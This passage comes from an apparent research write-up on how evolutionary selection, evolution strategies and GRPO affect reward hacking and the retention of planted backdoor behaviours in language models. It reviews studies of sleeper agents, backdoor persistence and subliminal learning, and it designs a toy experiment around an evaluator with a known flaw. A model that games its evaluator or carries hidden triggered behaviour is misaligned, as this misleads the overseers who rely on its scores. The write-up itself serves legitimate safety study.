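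Suppose the current network scores 0.80 and four copies score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76. ES compares the copies only with one another, so it moves the weights toward the noise added to the last two and away from the noise added to the first two. This probably helps because random noise in so many weights damages every copy by about the same amount, while the differences between copies still depend on which way the score slopes. The resulting step is much smaller than the noise. With σ = 0.0015, α = 0.00075 and 30 copies, as in one of the ES settings above, the random part of the step is about an eleventh the size of the noise. This kind of damage grows with the square of the distance moved, so the step causes less than a hundredth as much damage as the noise.

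Ordinary selection would behave differently here. A rule that keeps a copy only if it beats its parent would reject all four copies and stay at 0.80, and a rule that replaces the parent with the best copy would lower the score to 0.76. The absence of gaming under ES is therefore weak evidence about what happens when only the highest-scoring networks survive, as in the toy models.

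## How retention of hidden traits is measured, and what each method preserves

Two networks can get the same score and game the test equally often, yet differ in behaviour the test doesn't measure. The toy models predict how much of this behaviour survives. Checking this prediction requires a metric that works for both a population of abstract models and a single trained network.

Retention is a ratio:

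retention = strength of the trait afterwards / strength of the trait at the start

In a population, a trait's strength is the share of models that carry it. If 30 of Eicher's 300 founders hold a belief and 12 of the 300 final models do, retention is 40%.

In a single network, the trait's strength is how often the behaviour appears on inputs that should trigger it, minus how often it appears on matching inputs without the trigger. Suppose a network adds a planted phrase to 82% of its answers when the trigger is present and to 2% when it is absent. After training, the figures are 34% and 2%. The strength falls from 80 points to 32, so retention is again 40%. Without the subtraction, a network that had started adding the phrase to every answer would seem to have kept its trait perfectly. Retention can exceed 100%, because a trait can spread or grow stronger.

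The two 40% figures describe different situations. In the population, 12 models have the full belief and 288 don't have it at all, while the network has a weakened version of the whole behaviour. To compare them, an experimenter can train many networks, average the strength of the behaviour across them, and compare that with the toy model's average share of carriers over many runs. Sorting the networks into carriers and non-carriers is riskier because the result can depend on the cut-off. If every network in a group shows the behaviour on 20% of triggers, a cut-off of 10% gives a retention of 100% and a cut-off of 50% gives zero.

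### Lost, or just not triggered

A network can stop showing a trait without having lost it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a harmful command that coding models were meant to issue only when a certain comment appeared in the material they were working on. After ordinary further training, a model with 7 billion weights issued the command in 20% of trials when the trigger appeared at a random point in the work, but in only 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. Testing only the first position would have suggested that the behaviour was almost gone.

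The number of trials also limits what a test can detect. If a behaviour never appears in 100 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. Zhan and colleagues therefore also use a continuous measure, based on the probability the network assigns to the planted response. This can detect a fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, although at either rate the response would usually not appear in 100 trials.

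Retraining is another way to check whether a network has retained a trait. If a network that no longer shows the trait relearns it from 10 examples, while a similar network that never had it needs 200, something of the trait must have remained in the first network's weights.

Retention can be measured directly in Eicher's simulation, because a belief is either on a model's list or missing from it, whether or not a question activates it. The fairest equivalent in a network is the highest rate at which any reasonable set of triggers can elicit the hidden trait. Testing only one trigger format would overstate how much networks forget.

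### What chance does to a neutral trait

Biologists worked out long ago how a trait with no effect on reproduction fares in a population. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, built on work by Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright to calculate the chance that a gene variant eventually spreads to every member, which geneticists call fixation. Eicher's models are haploid, meaning that each has one copy of its information and one parent. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives a version of the formula that covers this case:

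chance of fixation = (1 − exp(−2Nsp)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns))

N is the number of models, p is the share that carry the trait at the start, and s is the trait's relative advantage in reproduction. At s = 0.02, carriers leave 2% more offspring on average. For a trait that starts in 5 of 50 models, the formula gives:

| Advantage, s | Chance that the trait takes over |
|---|---|
| −0.02 | 3.5% |
| 0 | 10% |
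| 0.02 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 63% |

As s approaches zero, the chance of fixation approaches the starting share, so a neutral trait that starts at 10% takes over 10% of the time. This is because, as *Structural Drift* points out, the expected number of copies of a neutral variant stays constant from one generation to the next. Without mutation, the share must eventually reach 0 or 100%, so it can average 10% only by reaching 100% in one run out of ten.

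Average retention can be 100% even when the trait has vanished in nine runs out of ten. An experimenter with only a few runs would then probably see the trait vanish every time. Even 50 runs would often not be enough to distinguish a neutral trait from one with a 2% advantage.

Variation disappears at a steady rate. In a population of 50, two models picked at random from the next generation have a 1/50 chance of sharing a parent, in which case they cannot differ. The expected variation, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen models differ, therefore falls by 1/50 of its current value each generation. About half remains after 34 generations, and 13% after 100.

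Mutation also steadily removes traits. Eicher's simulation has an expected retention of 37% after 100 generations, so a neutral trait that starts in 10% of the models falls to an expected share of 3.7%, assuming that replacements almost never bring it back.

Separately trained networks do not compete, so fixation has no counterpart among them. If 10 networks out of 100 have a planted trait and training does not affect it, 10 still have it at the end. The expected share is also 10% under drift without mutation, but there the actual share varies between repeats, while here it stays at 10%. Researchers can therefore use the spread between repeats to distinguish the two processes when the averages agree.

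### Traits carried along by others

A trait can also spread because its carriers happen to have another trait that is favoured. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, showed that when a favourable gene takes over a population, the frequencies of closely linked genes change with it. They estimated that this effect reduces neutral variation more than random fixation does in populations of a million or more, and perhaps in populations as small as ten thousand. Barton (2000), in *Genetic hitchhiking*, makes the more general point that selection on some genes inevitably disturbs others, even those with no direct effect on fitness.

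In a hypothetical population of 100 models, 20 hold a belief that raises their score. A second trait, which has no effect on the score, is present in 8 of these 20 high scorers and 2 of the other 80, so 10% of the population has it. If each high scorer leaves 1.5 times as many offspring as each other model, the trait's expected share rises to 12.7% after one generation. As the high scorers take over, it approaches 40%, apart from chance losses.

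The rise depends on the trait's initial association with high scores. If the trait were equally common among high and low scorers, selection would still carry it to fixation in some runs and eliminate it in others, but its average share across runs would not change.

In sexual species, the reshuffling of genes gradually breaks associations between traits. Eicher's models copy a parent's whole list of beliefs, so two beliefs can separate only when one is replaced, which has a 1% chance of happening to each belief per generation. If one model's descendants take over in ten generations, about 90% of them will still have any given neutral belief that their ancestor held.

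In a toy model, an experimenter can remove the association between the trait and the score by assigning the trait to founders at random. In a network, the association comes from weights that affect both, so the experimenter would have to plant a different trait, or plant it differently, to change the association. A trait that is neutral in the simulation may therefore be linked or penalised in the network.

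### What gradient training leaves alone

Suppose a network has a unit that responds only to a trigger phrase and outputs zero for every training example. Small changes to the unit's weights don't affect any training answer, so the gradient for those weights is zero. Ordinary gradient descent would leave the unit unchanged, however long training lasted.

Weight decay is one exception, because some optimisers, including AdamW, can shrink every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, the fraction is 0.0001, and after 10,000 steps an otherwise untouched weight has 37% of its original size. The share of beliefs left in Eicher's simulation after 100 generations is also 37%, but decay shrinks the weight by the same proportion in every run, while random replacement removes the belief from only some models. Nor does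 a weight at 37% of its original size imply that the trait has 37% of its original strength.

Weight decay has little effect in short fine-tuning runs. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the same decay setting would shrink a weight by less than 0.01% over 80 steps.

Interference through shared weights is a more serious exception. Zhan and colleagues describe it with an approximation for one training step:

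trait loss after ≈ trait loss before − η · (G_trait · G_task)

Here η is the learning rate. The trait loss is low when the network is likely to give the planted response to a trigger. G_trait is the gradient of that loss, and G_task is the gradient of the loss on ordinary training examples. As in the earlier comparison of selection and gradient ascent, training on ordinary examples strengthens the trait if the inner product of the two gradients is positive and weakens it if the product is negative.

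Before the further training began, Zhan and colleagues projected the task gradient onto the direction of the trait's gradient. The result was negative in all three of their models: −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135. Training on ordinary programming tasks should therefore have started to erode the planted behaviour, although none of those tasks contained the trigger. In the toy models' terms, the trait was at least mildly penalised, even though it looked neutral. This prediction relies on an approximation that holds only for small steps, and the gradients change as training continues.

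GRPO also has a kind of drift, because it learns from a sample of answers. Suppose a harmless habit appears in one of eight answers to a prompt, and four of the eight pass. The update makes the habit more likely if that answer passed and less likely if it failed. These effects cancel out on average, but chance can make the habit more or less common in any single run.

### Forgetting under evolution strategies and GRPO

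Evolution strategies (ES) should erode neutral traits more than GRPO does, because they keep moving the weights at random in directions that don't affect the score. Published comparisons mostly test general abilities, such as common sense and reading, rather than a deliberately planted trait.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, on 200 examples of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. At each stage they also tested the model on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description.

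Under ES, accuracy on Countdown levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling as training continued and ended about 10% below its peak. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

Abdi and colleagues link this to the size and spread of the weight changes. About 95% of the weights moved by less than one millionth under GRPO, while ES changed nearly all of them. After 500 rounds, the ES network had moved roughly a thousand times as far from its starting point as the GRPO network had.

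The random-walk formula predicts that ES would change nearly every weight. With the settings used, an average weight should move by about 0.002 in 500 rounds, two thousand times the threshold for counting it as changed. Finding few unchanged weights therefore adds little evidence that this movement caused the forgetting. The timing of the forgetting is more informative. It continued after the score stopped rising, as it should if random movement is the cause.

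These results come from one training task, one test of earlier ability and 30 perturbed copies per round. The GRPO runs had a small penalty (weight 0.001) for drifting from the starting model, while the ES runs had none.

Hoy, Wang and Pan removed that last difference in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* by turning off the GRPO penalty. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no questions about short texts. They also tested it on MMLU, which measures general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and IFEval, which checks whether answers follow exact instructions, such as a length limit. Neither was used in training.

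| Stage | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.5% | 77.5% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| After Countdown | 77.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| After mathematics | 76.2% | 77.5% | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| After chemistry | 74.6% | 78.0% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| After yes-or-no questions | 73.8% | 78.3% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Total change, in points | −3.7 | +0.8 | +2.2 | −1.3 |

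MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a fall of 3.7 points is far too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and neither IFEval change is clearly different from zero. These results don't show how much scores vary between training runs, so even the MMLU decline might differ in another run.

GRPO kept general knowledge without a penalty for drifting, so the penalty in the experiment by Abdi and colleagues is probably not the main reason GRPO forgot so little.

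### An ability that later training did not score

The same experiment contains something closer to a hidden trait. The model learned Countdown in the first stage, and nothing in the next three stages scored it. Subtracting the model's accuracy before any training and applying the definition of retention gives the last column:

| Model and method | Before training | After learning Countdown | After three more tasks | Retention |
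|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ES | 20.8% | 74.5% | 64.9% | 82% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 17.2% | 69.2% | 70.5% | 103% |
| Llama, ES | 2.4% | 37.4% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Llama, GRPO | 1.8% | 37.8% | 40.3% | 107% |

In both model families, GRPO preserved the whole ability and ES lost some of it. The Qwen figures are averages of three runs, and the final ES accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across them, so the Qwen difference is suggestive at best. The Llama figures come from one run of each method.

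ES was sometimes steadier than GRPO. After the chemistry stage, the standard deviation of chemistry accuracy across runs was 1.0 points for ES and 7.3 for GRPO. GRPO had also barely improved on chemistry on average, while ES had gained 11 points.

Countdown is an imperfect stand-in for a neutral trait, because practice in mathematics may help with it. Qwen's Countdown accuracy under ES also changed unevenly, rising slightly after mathematics, falling by less than 3 points after chemistry, and then falling by nearly 8 points after the yes-or-no questions. Random movement at a constant rate would more likely cause a gradual decline, so the last task may have interfered with Countdown directly.

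With 300 rounds per task instead of 100, ES lost much more of what it had learned earlier, although it usually did better on the task it was training on. Retention measured under ES therefore depends on when training stops, even if the score has already levelled off.

A further test shows that the damage depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. Hoy, Wang and Pan moved the trained networks' weights along the direction in which each method had changed them and measured scores on MMLU and IFEval. Scores fell faster per unit of distance along the GRPO direction than along the ES direction, which had much the same effect as a random one. GRPO preserved these abilities in training because it moved the weights only a short distance.

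### Why a low KL divergence did not prevent forgetting

These results seem to conflict with the conciseness experiment, in which ES drifted less from the starting model than GRPO did. The measure there was KL divergence, and the result depends on the prompts used to calculate it.

In the first stage of the sequential experiment, ES also had a lower KL divergence than GRPO on Countdown itself (0.21 versus 0.38). Elsewhere, GRPO's was often lower. In the median run, learning Countdown shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.137 under ES and 0.012 under GRPO. Learning mathematics then shifted them by a further 0.313 under ES and 0.010 under GRPO.

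The score constrains a model's answers only on the prompts it covers, so a KL divergence measured only on the training task can miss most of the drift that matters for hidden traits. Hoy, Wang and Pan add that differences in the tasks or models may also explain part of the conflict.

Dividing the average shift on the three other tasks by the shift on the task being trained gives a ratio of 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.11 across three runs. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. In one GRPO run, learning chemistry produced a KL divergence of 4.4 on the yes-or-no questions, larger than any shift in the ES runs.

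In Abdi and colleagues' experiments, too, KL divergence did not reliably indicate forgetting. Under ES, higher divergence went with lower HellaSwag accuracy, but under GRPO the two were not associated.

### A result that points the other way

Ba and colleagues found that ES moved networks 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet mostly preserved abilities outside the training task. They trained three models on school mathematics problems and tested them on five other kinds of task. From their published scores, average single-attempt accuracy on those five changed as follows:

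| Model | ES, change in points | GRPO, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 |

GRPO did slightly better in every case, but ES caused no fall close to the one Abdi and colleagues reported, even in the same 1.5-billion-weight model. When each model had 32 attempts per question, ES raised the average on the five tasks and GRPO lowered it.

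Ba and colleagues suggest that the forgetting Abdi and colleagues found came from overfitting to a small training set of only 200 examples. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in the training task and in the tests of earlier ability. Nobody has settled the question by changing only the number of examples.

They also took networks trained with ES and reset the smallest weight changes to zero, which removed well over half of all changes in every model. Accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable until they had reset a very large share. The same procedure could test whether drift, the random movement of weights during training, erases a hidden trait. If resetting the small changes restored the trait, drift would be the likely cause of its disappearance.

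Retention of a planted behaviour is easier to interpret than retention of general abilities, because the planted behaviour has a known trigger and starting strength. General abilities can decline for many reasons, and training on one task may exercise some of those abilities. None of the ES experiments described here used a planted behaviour, so the evidence on planted traits comes from gradient training.

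### Planted behaviours under further training

The best-known early study is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code when a trigger was present. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, the behaviour persisted through safety training with PPO, the policy gradient method that preceded GRPO. In one setting it became slightly more frequent, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might reflect noise or the model's improved ability.

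*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert et al., 2025) reports a similar result with GRPO. Training on task success improved the models' performance on ordinary tasks but left the planted behaviour essentially unchanged.

Zhan and colleagues followed a planted behaviour through two kinds of training. First, the models learned to imitate recorded solutions to programming tasks, a method known as supervised fine-tuning, for 3,000 updates. They then practised tasks under GRPO for 150 steps, with full reward for solving a task and partial reward for a nearly correct attempt. The table gives the share of 100 triggered trials in which the planted behaviour appeared:

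| Model size | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The behaviour never appeared in the 100 matching trials without a trigger at any stage of GRPO training, so these rates need no correction. Retention over the whole process was between 7% and 20%, and almost all of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning. The rate fell unevenly during that stage and sometimes rose again. Further fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight model reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

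Retention through GRPO alone was 88%, 100% and 114%. The first and last figures each reflect a difference of one trial in 100, so they are consistent with no change. With the trigger at the first possible position, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. This rise is only about one and a half standard errors, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would replicate.

GRPO may have preserved hidden traits because it changed the models little, so the comparison doesn't establish that imitation erases such traits and reinforcement learning preserves them. GRPO ran for a twentieth as many steps as imitation, although each step may involve a different amount of training. It also changed the models' ordinary performance very little. On a separate set of programming problems, the smallest model solved 6.7% both before and after GRPO, the middle one went from 6.7% to 9.0%, and the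 largest went from 5.3% to 4.7%.

Planting the behaviour also reduced the share of those problems that the largest model solved, from 33.7% to 6.7%. Planting therefore changed more than the intended behaviour, and training that repaired the damage might also have weakened the planted behaviour.

Still, the results show that a trait can persist after training stops rewarding it. This is consistent with the general expectation that gradient training preserves behaviour when changing it would do little to reduce the loss. The results cannot show whether mutation and selection would preserve less of the same trait.

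### Inheritance through unrelated data

Both retention measures rest on the assumption that a trait can survive only in a copied list or in the weights of a continuing network. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, describes another route. In one experiment, they prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the filtered sequences, which contained only numbers. After training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

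A short calculation shows why a shared starting point can matter. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the trait. Let J be the table of slopes that describes how each output responds to each weight. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η · JᵀJδ, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. The inner product of this step with δ is

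η · |Jδ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly toward the teacher in weight space, even when the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. If the two networks had started from unrelated weights, this argument would not apply. It also guarantees movement toward the teacher's weights only, and the trait itself might still fail to appear.

If a network with a planted trait writes the examples used in later training, those examples may strengthen the trait even though they never mention it. The trait would then be linked to the training data and retained more than a neutral trait. Examples written by people, a simple program or an unrelated model would reduce that risk.

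## How to build a matched experiment

### Single runs or lineages

The experimenter first has to decide what corresponds to one "model" in the toy model. Eicher writes that the simulations are best understood as evolution among populations of AI models, selected by markets and institutions. Inheritance corresponds to developers building a new model from an old one, or reusing its data or architecture. Mutation corresponds to new mixtures of data and new rounds of fine-tuning. Users and money go to the models that score high on benchmarks, so those models get more successors. On this reading, an entire training run with thousands of gradient steps is a single mutation.

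A single gradient run therefore tests an extension of Eicher's model, the idea that training changes one network the way selection changes a population. Testing the model itself requires a lineage in which, over many generations, several networks each train briefly, are scored, and are copied according to their scores.

The two levels can give very different results. Suppose 10% of short runs produce a network that games the test, which raises its score by 0.1. If softmax selection with β = 20 then acts on ten networks, one of which games the test, that network is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as each of the others to be a parent. The expected share of gaming networks rises from 10% to about 45% after one round of selection and 86% after two. The training is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from selection among the runs.

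Both versions are worth running because the toy model might describe populations correctly but fail on single runs. Lineages are closer to what Eicher and Harris describe, but much of the pressure from a flawed evaluator acts within a single run, which is also where a developer would most want a forecast.

### A task with a known flaw

The following illustrative design is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Each item is a string of 20 bits. The right answer is whichever value is more common among bits 1 to 5, so a string that begins 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 has the answer 1. A share e of the items have bit 7 set to 1 as a marker, and on these the evaluator wrongly gives credit for repeating bit 6 instead of for the right answer. Bit 6 is random and matches the right answer half the time.

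At e = 0.4, a network that is always right gets credit for all the unmarked items and half the marked ones, so it scores 80%. A network that solves the unmarked items and repeats bit 6 on the marked ones scores 100% but is right only 80% of the time.

Most networks will fall somewhere in between. Let U be the share of unmarked items that a network gets right, and let h be the share of marked items on which it follows bit 6. If it is as accurate on the remaining marked items as on the unmarked ones, then

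measured score = 0.2 + 0.6U + 0.2h

true value = U − 0.4h(U − 0.5)

The starting networks should have room to improve both honestly and by gaming. The experimenter can train them on the right answers and stop at 75% accuracy, which gives a measured score of 65%.

The audit items are marked items on which bit 6 differs from the right answer. Because there are only two possible answers, every wrong answer on these items matches bit 6, so an ordinary mistake looks like gaming. A starting network that ignores bit 6 would have a gaming rate of 25% because it gets a quarter of the items wrong. Retesting each item with bit 7 changed to 0 solves this because following bit 6 no longer earns credit there. If a network repeats bit 6 on 37% of the marked items and on 10% of their unmarked versions, then h is (0.37 − 0.10)/0.90, or 30%.

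Because the task is small, the experimenter can calculate a finished network's score and true value exactly by running it on all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. The training methods still use only samples.

### Planting the hidden trait

The hidden trait uses a second output, which the evaluator never reads. This output tends to switch on when bits 16 to 20 are all 1, which happens in one in 32 random strings. The evaluator's test excludes strings with this trigger.

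To control how the trait relates to the score, the experimenter can build two units into the network by hand. One responds only to the trigger and connects to the second output with weight w. The other responds when bits 6 and 7 are both 1 and pushes the answer toward 1 with weight u. Raising u from its starting value of 0 makes the network follow bit 6 more often on marked items, so it raises the score. Three versions of the network differ only in how w depends on u:

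| Hidden trait | Rule for w | Value of w if u rises from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | separate weight, starting at 2 | 2 |
| Linked | w = 2 + u | 2.5 |
| Penalised | w = 2 − u | 1.5 |

The trait should start at moderate strength, perhaps appearing in response to 80% of triggers, so that it has room to grow as well as shrink.

Plain gradient descent should leave the hand-built neutral trait unchanged, so retention below 100% would suggest weight decay or a programming error. The hand-built version is mainly a check on the experiment, and its result under gradient training is weak evidence about ordinary networks.

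A second set of starting networks should therefore learn the trigger response through training, using the same hidden units as the main task. The inner product of the trait's gradient with the score's gradient determines whether the trait starts out neutral, linked or penalised, and the experimenter can calculate it for each starting network.

### The arms

Suppose the toy model predicts that h will reach 30%, and policy gradient produces 90%. With only these two results, the mismatch could come from the toy model's lists of beliefs, the use of gradients, or the way policy gradient samples answers. The experiment's other arms, or separately run parts, help tell these explanations apart.

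| Arm | What it does | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract toy model | copies, mutates and selects lists of beliefs, with inputs measured on the starting networks | supplies the prediction |
| Weight evolution | mutates 50 copies of a network and picks parents by softmax | against the toy model: whether lists of beliefs can stand in for weights |
| ES | uses the scores of 30 perturbed copies to move one network | against weight evolution: survival of copies or a blended step |
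| Policy gradient | samples answers and makes credited ones likelier | against ES: random changes to weights or to answers |
| Supervised gradient descent | trains on the evaluator's key, the list of credited answers | against policy gradient: whether the network has to find those answers itself |
| Lineages | trains ten networks briefly by policy gradient and picks parents by softmax | against policy gradient: selection among trained networks |

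In this task, supervised training and policy gradient get nearly the same information, because if one of the two answers earns no credit, the other must be the credited one. They differ mainly in how they use it. If a network gives the credited answer with probability p, ordinary supervised training raises that answer's logit at a rate of 1 − p, while plain policy gradient raises it at a rate of p(1 − p), which is much slower when p is small. If gaming appears early in the supervised arm and late under policy gradient, this slow start for rare answers is a likely reason.

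In the lineage arm, the experimenter also has to choose what the short runs train on. One option is the flawed score, so that training and selection push in the same direction, much as when a developer trains directly for a benchmark. The other is to train on correct answers and use the flawed evaluator only to choose parents. This is closer to Eicher's mutation, which replaces beliefs without regard to the test. Both versions are worth running, because gaming in the first could come entirely from the training.

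Labels such as "evolution" and "reinforcement learning" can hide these differences. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) let small neural networks compete for space and energy on a grid. One set of rules evolved all the main weights, another evolved some and trained the rest by reinforcement learning, and a third trained them all by reinforcement learning. But even the third kept reproduction and selection, averaged the parents' weights, and reset the output layer at birth. Ge and Cheng therefore describe their comparison as between particular combinations of rules rather than pure methods.

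Their experiment also shows how easy it is to overcount evidence. They ran 198 evaluation jobs on 18 saved networks, but each of the six conditions had only three independent training runs, so they treat three as the sample size. Their planned measure of survival was uninformative because every result was at the bottom of the scale. Before committing to a full design, the experimenter should run a pilot of the 20-bit task to check that both gaming and retention can vary.

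### Running each method on meaningless scores

Hidden traits can change even when the score carries no information. Each arm needs a control to measure this drift. The control should break the connection between behaviour and score but keep everything else as close to the original as possible.

In weight evolution, the control randomly assigns the 50 scores from each generation of the real run to its own networks. Some networks still leave many copies and others leave none, as in the real run, but a network's behaviour no longer affects how many copies it leaves. Reusing the real scores is better than shuffling the control's own, because those might vary more or less than the real ones, which would change the amount of drift. The same procedure works for ES.

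A random-reward control needs more care with policy gradient, because random rewards can cause more updates than the real scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used a random reward for GRPO that was 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A group causes no update when all its rewards are equal. With eight answers per group, these coin flips give 99% of groups a mix of ones and zeros, so nearly every group causes an update. In a real run where 99% of answers pass, only about 8% of groups do. The control would then make about thirteen times as many updates as the real run and exaggerate the drift. It can avoid this by shuffling the real run's rewards within each group.

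Random rewards can also have a systematic effect in language models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses a report of striking gains on a mathematics benchmark after training with them. One explanation is that clipping, which limits how far an update can change an answer's probability, may favour answers the model already prefers, but other findings conflict with this. The simplest way to avoid clipping in the 20-bit experiment is to make only one update from each batch of answers, because clipping has no effect when the probabilities haven't changed yet.

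For supervised training, several runs on the real key, with the items in different random orders, give a better estimate of drift (how much chance alone affects the trait) than runs on a shuffled key. A shuffled key teaches the network that either answer is equally likely, which damages the skills it started with.

The score affects a lineage in two places, in training and in the choice of parents, so the experimenter should shuffle the scores separately in each. If gaming persists with shuffled selection scores but disappears with shuffled training scores, the gradient steps are producing it.

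*Reasoning or Memorization?* also used an inverted reward, which gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones. An inverted evaluator would be a useful extra control here, because reversing the score should reverse the initial direction of change in linked and penalised traits but have no systematic effect on the direction of drift.

### What the arms must share

All arms must use the same evaluator and the same items in the same order. Order can matter a great deal. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four orderings of programming problems for real training runs, and hacking became dominant 96.6% later, on average, than under four baseline orderings of the same problems. If weight evolution reused 200 fixed items while policy gradient trained on new ones at every step, an apparent difference between the methods might come entirely from the items.

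The starting networks must match too. If weight evolution began with 50 different networks and policy gradient with only one, selection could favor a founder that already tended to game. In the main comparison, every arm should start from the same network, and the experimenter should repeat the whole comparison with many starting networks. To test Eicher's predictions about founders, the experimenter can start another weight-evolution run with 50 different networks and do a separate gradient run from each of them.

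Each evaluator call scores one answer to one item, or looks up one answer in the key. The methods use very different numbers of calls for each generation or step:

| Arm | Calls per generation or step | Amount of search for one million calls |
|---|---|---|
| Weight evolution | 50 networks × 200 items = 10,000 | 100 generations |
| ES | 30 copies × 200 items = 6,000 | 166 rounds |
| Policy gradient | 25 items × 8 answers = 200 | 5,000 steps |
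| Supervised | 200 items = 200 | 5,000 steps |
| Lineages | 10 networks × 2,200 = 22,000 | 45 generations |

Each network in the lineage arm uses 2,000 calls for ten training steps and another 200 for selection. No choice of settings makes a generation equivalent to a gradient step. After 100 generations, weight evolution would have used a million calls, whereas policy gradient would have used only 20,000 after 100 steps. A finding that evolution games more "after 100 steps" could therefore be due to its receiving fifty times as much feedback.

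Both methods must get the same amount of tuning, because choosing the settings with the highest measured score is itself a round of selection by a flawed test. In their comparison on the Countdown number puzzle, Qiu and colleagues used one fixed group of settings for ES but searched for the best settings in every reinforcement learning experiment. They call this comparison conservative, and it is for their claim that ES learns better. In a comparison of gaming, though, the same imbalance could favour ES, because the search could pick reinforcement learning settings that game the test more.

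Suppose each group of settings has a 20% chance of producing a gaming network, and gaming networks always score highest. A method run with one group of settings ends up with a gaming network 20% of the time. An otherwise identical method run with twelve groups ends up with one 93% of the time if only the highest scorer is kept.

Every arm should therefore try the same number of settings, on starting networks that the experimenter won't use again. A good criterion for choosing a setting is how quickly it reaches a score of 75%, which an honest network can achieve. The experimenter should not choose settings by true value, because tuning one arm with the audit would give it information the others lack. Moya and colleagues show that correctness labels from an audit can guide training toward fewer accepted errors and more correct answers, which the score alone cannot guarantee.

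The way networks answer can also create a false difference. Qiu and colleagues scored the perturbed copies in ES by their most likely answers, whereas GRPO learns from randomly sampled ones. Suppose a network assigns the gaming answer a probability of 51% on every audit item. Its gaming rate is 51% if it samples and 100% if it always gives its most likely answer. The audit should use both procedures for every arm.

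### Equal scores and equal numbers of calls

After one million calls each, one method may have learned much more than another. Qiu and colleagues gave all methods the same number of training evaluations on Countdown, and ES usually needed less than 20% of them to match reinforcement learning's performance. If two methods go through the same stages of learning at different speeds, comparing them after an equal number of calls can make the faster one look more prone to gaming.

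For instance, a slow method might have U = 85% and h = 20% after a million calls, for a score of 75%. A faster one might have U = 95% and h = 65%, for a score of 90%. The slower method might reach the same state later.

Comparing networks at equal measured scores solves this problem. Networks with the same score can still differ greatly in behaviour:

| Unmarked items right (U) | Marked items gamed (h) | Measured score | True value |
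|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 30% | 80% | 85% |
| 75% | 75% | 80% | 68% |

This comparison works best at scores below 80%, because no network can score higher than that in this task without some gaming. At 90%, even a network with perfect accuracy on unmarked items must have h = 50%, and a less accurate one must game more. We would therefore learn little about the methods from finding that much gaming in every arm.

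Comparing networks at equal scores also leaves out any run that never reaches the chosen score. If an honest method stays at 80% and the experimenter compares only networks at 85%, the results omit the most honest runs. Comparing networks after equal numbers of calls keeps those runs in. Both comparisons are necessary, with the score levels (perhaps 70%, 75% and 80%) and the call limits fixed in advance.

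The experimenter should calculate these scores on all the strings the test allows. If 50 networks each have a true score of 75%, the luckiest will typically score about 7 points too high on a sample of 200 items. An experimenter who picks the best network of a generation by its sampled score and pairs it with a single gradient-trained network would therefore be comparing networks with different true scores.

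Retention figures should also come with the score and the number of calls, because drift can keep eroding a neutral trait after the score levels off.

### Measuring the toy model's inputs in advance

A toy model with adjustable inputs can match almost any single result if the experimenter chooses the inputs after seeing it. All the inputs must therefore come from the starting networks, and the experimenter should publish the forecast, or at least file a dated copy, before looking at any gradient results. Deng and colleagues followed a similar rule for the training recipes they wanted to forecast, sampling answers from each untrained model but using nothing from its later training. Their simulator did learn from other gradient runs, which the toy model must not do.

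The starting level of gaming comes from the audit. With larger models, the experimenter also needs to distinguish kinds of wrong answers. In one of Deng and colleagues' programming environments, ordinary incorrect programs that passed the visible tests were fairly common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A single starting rate for all wrong answers that pass would have hidden the hard-coding.

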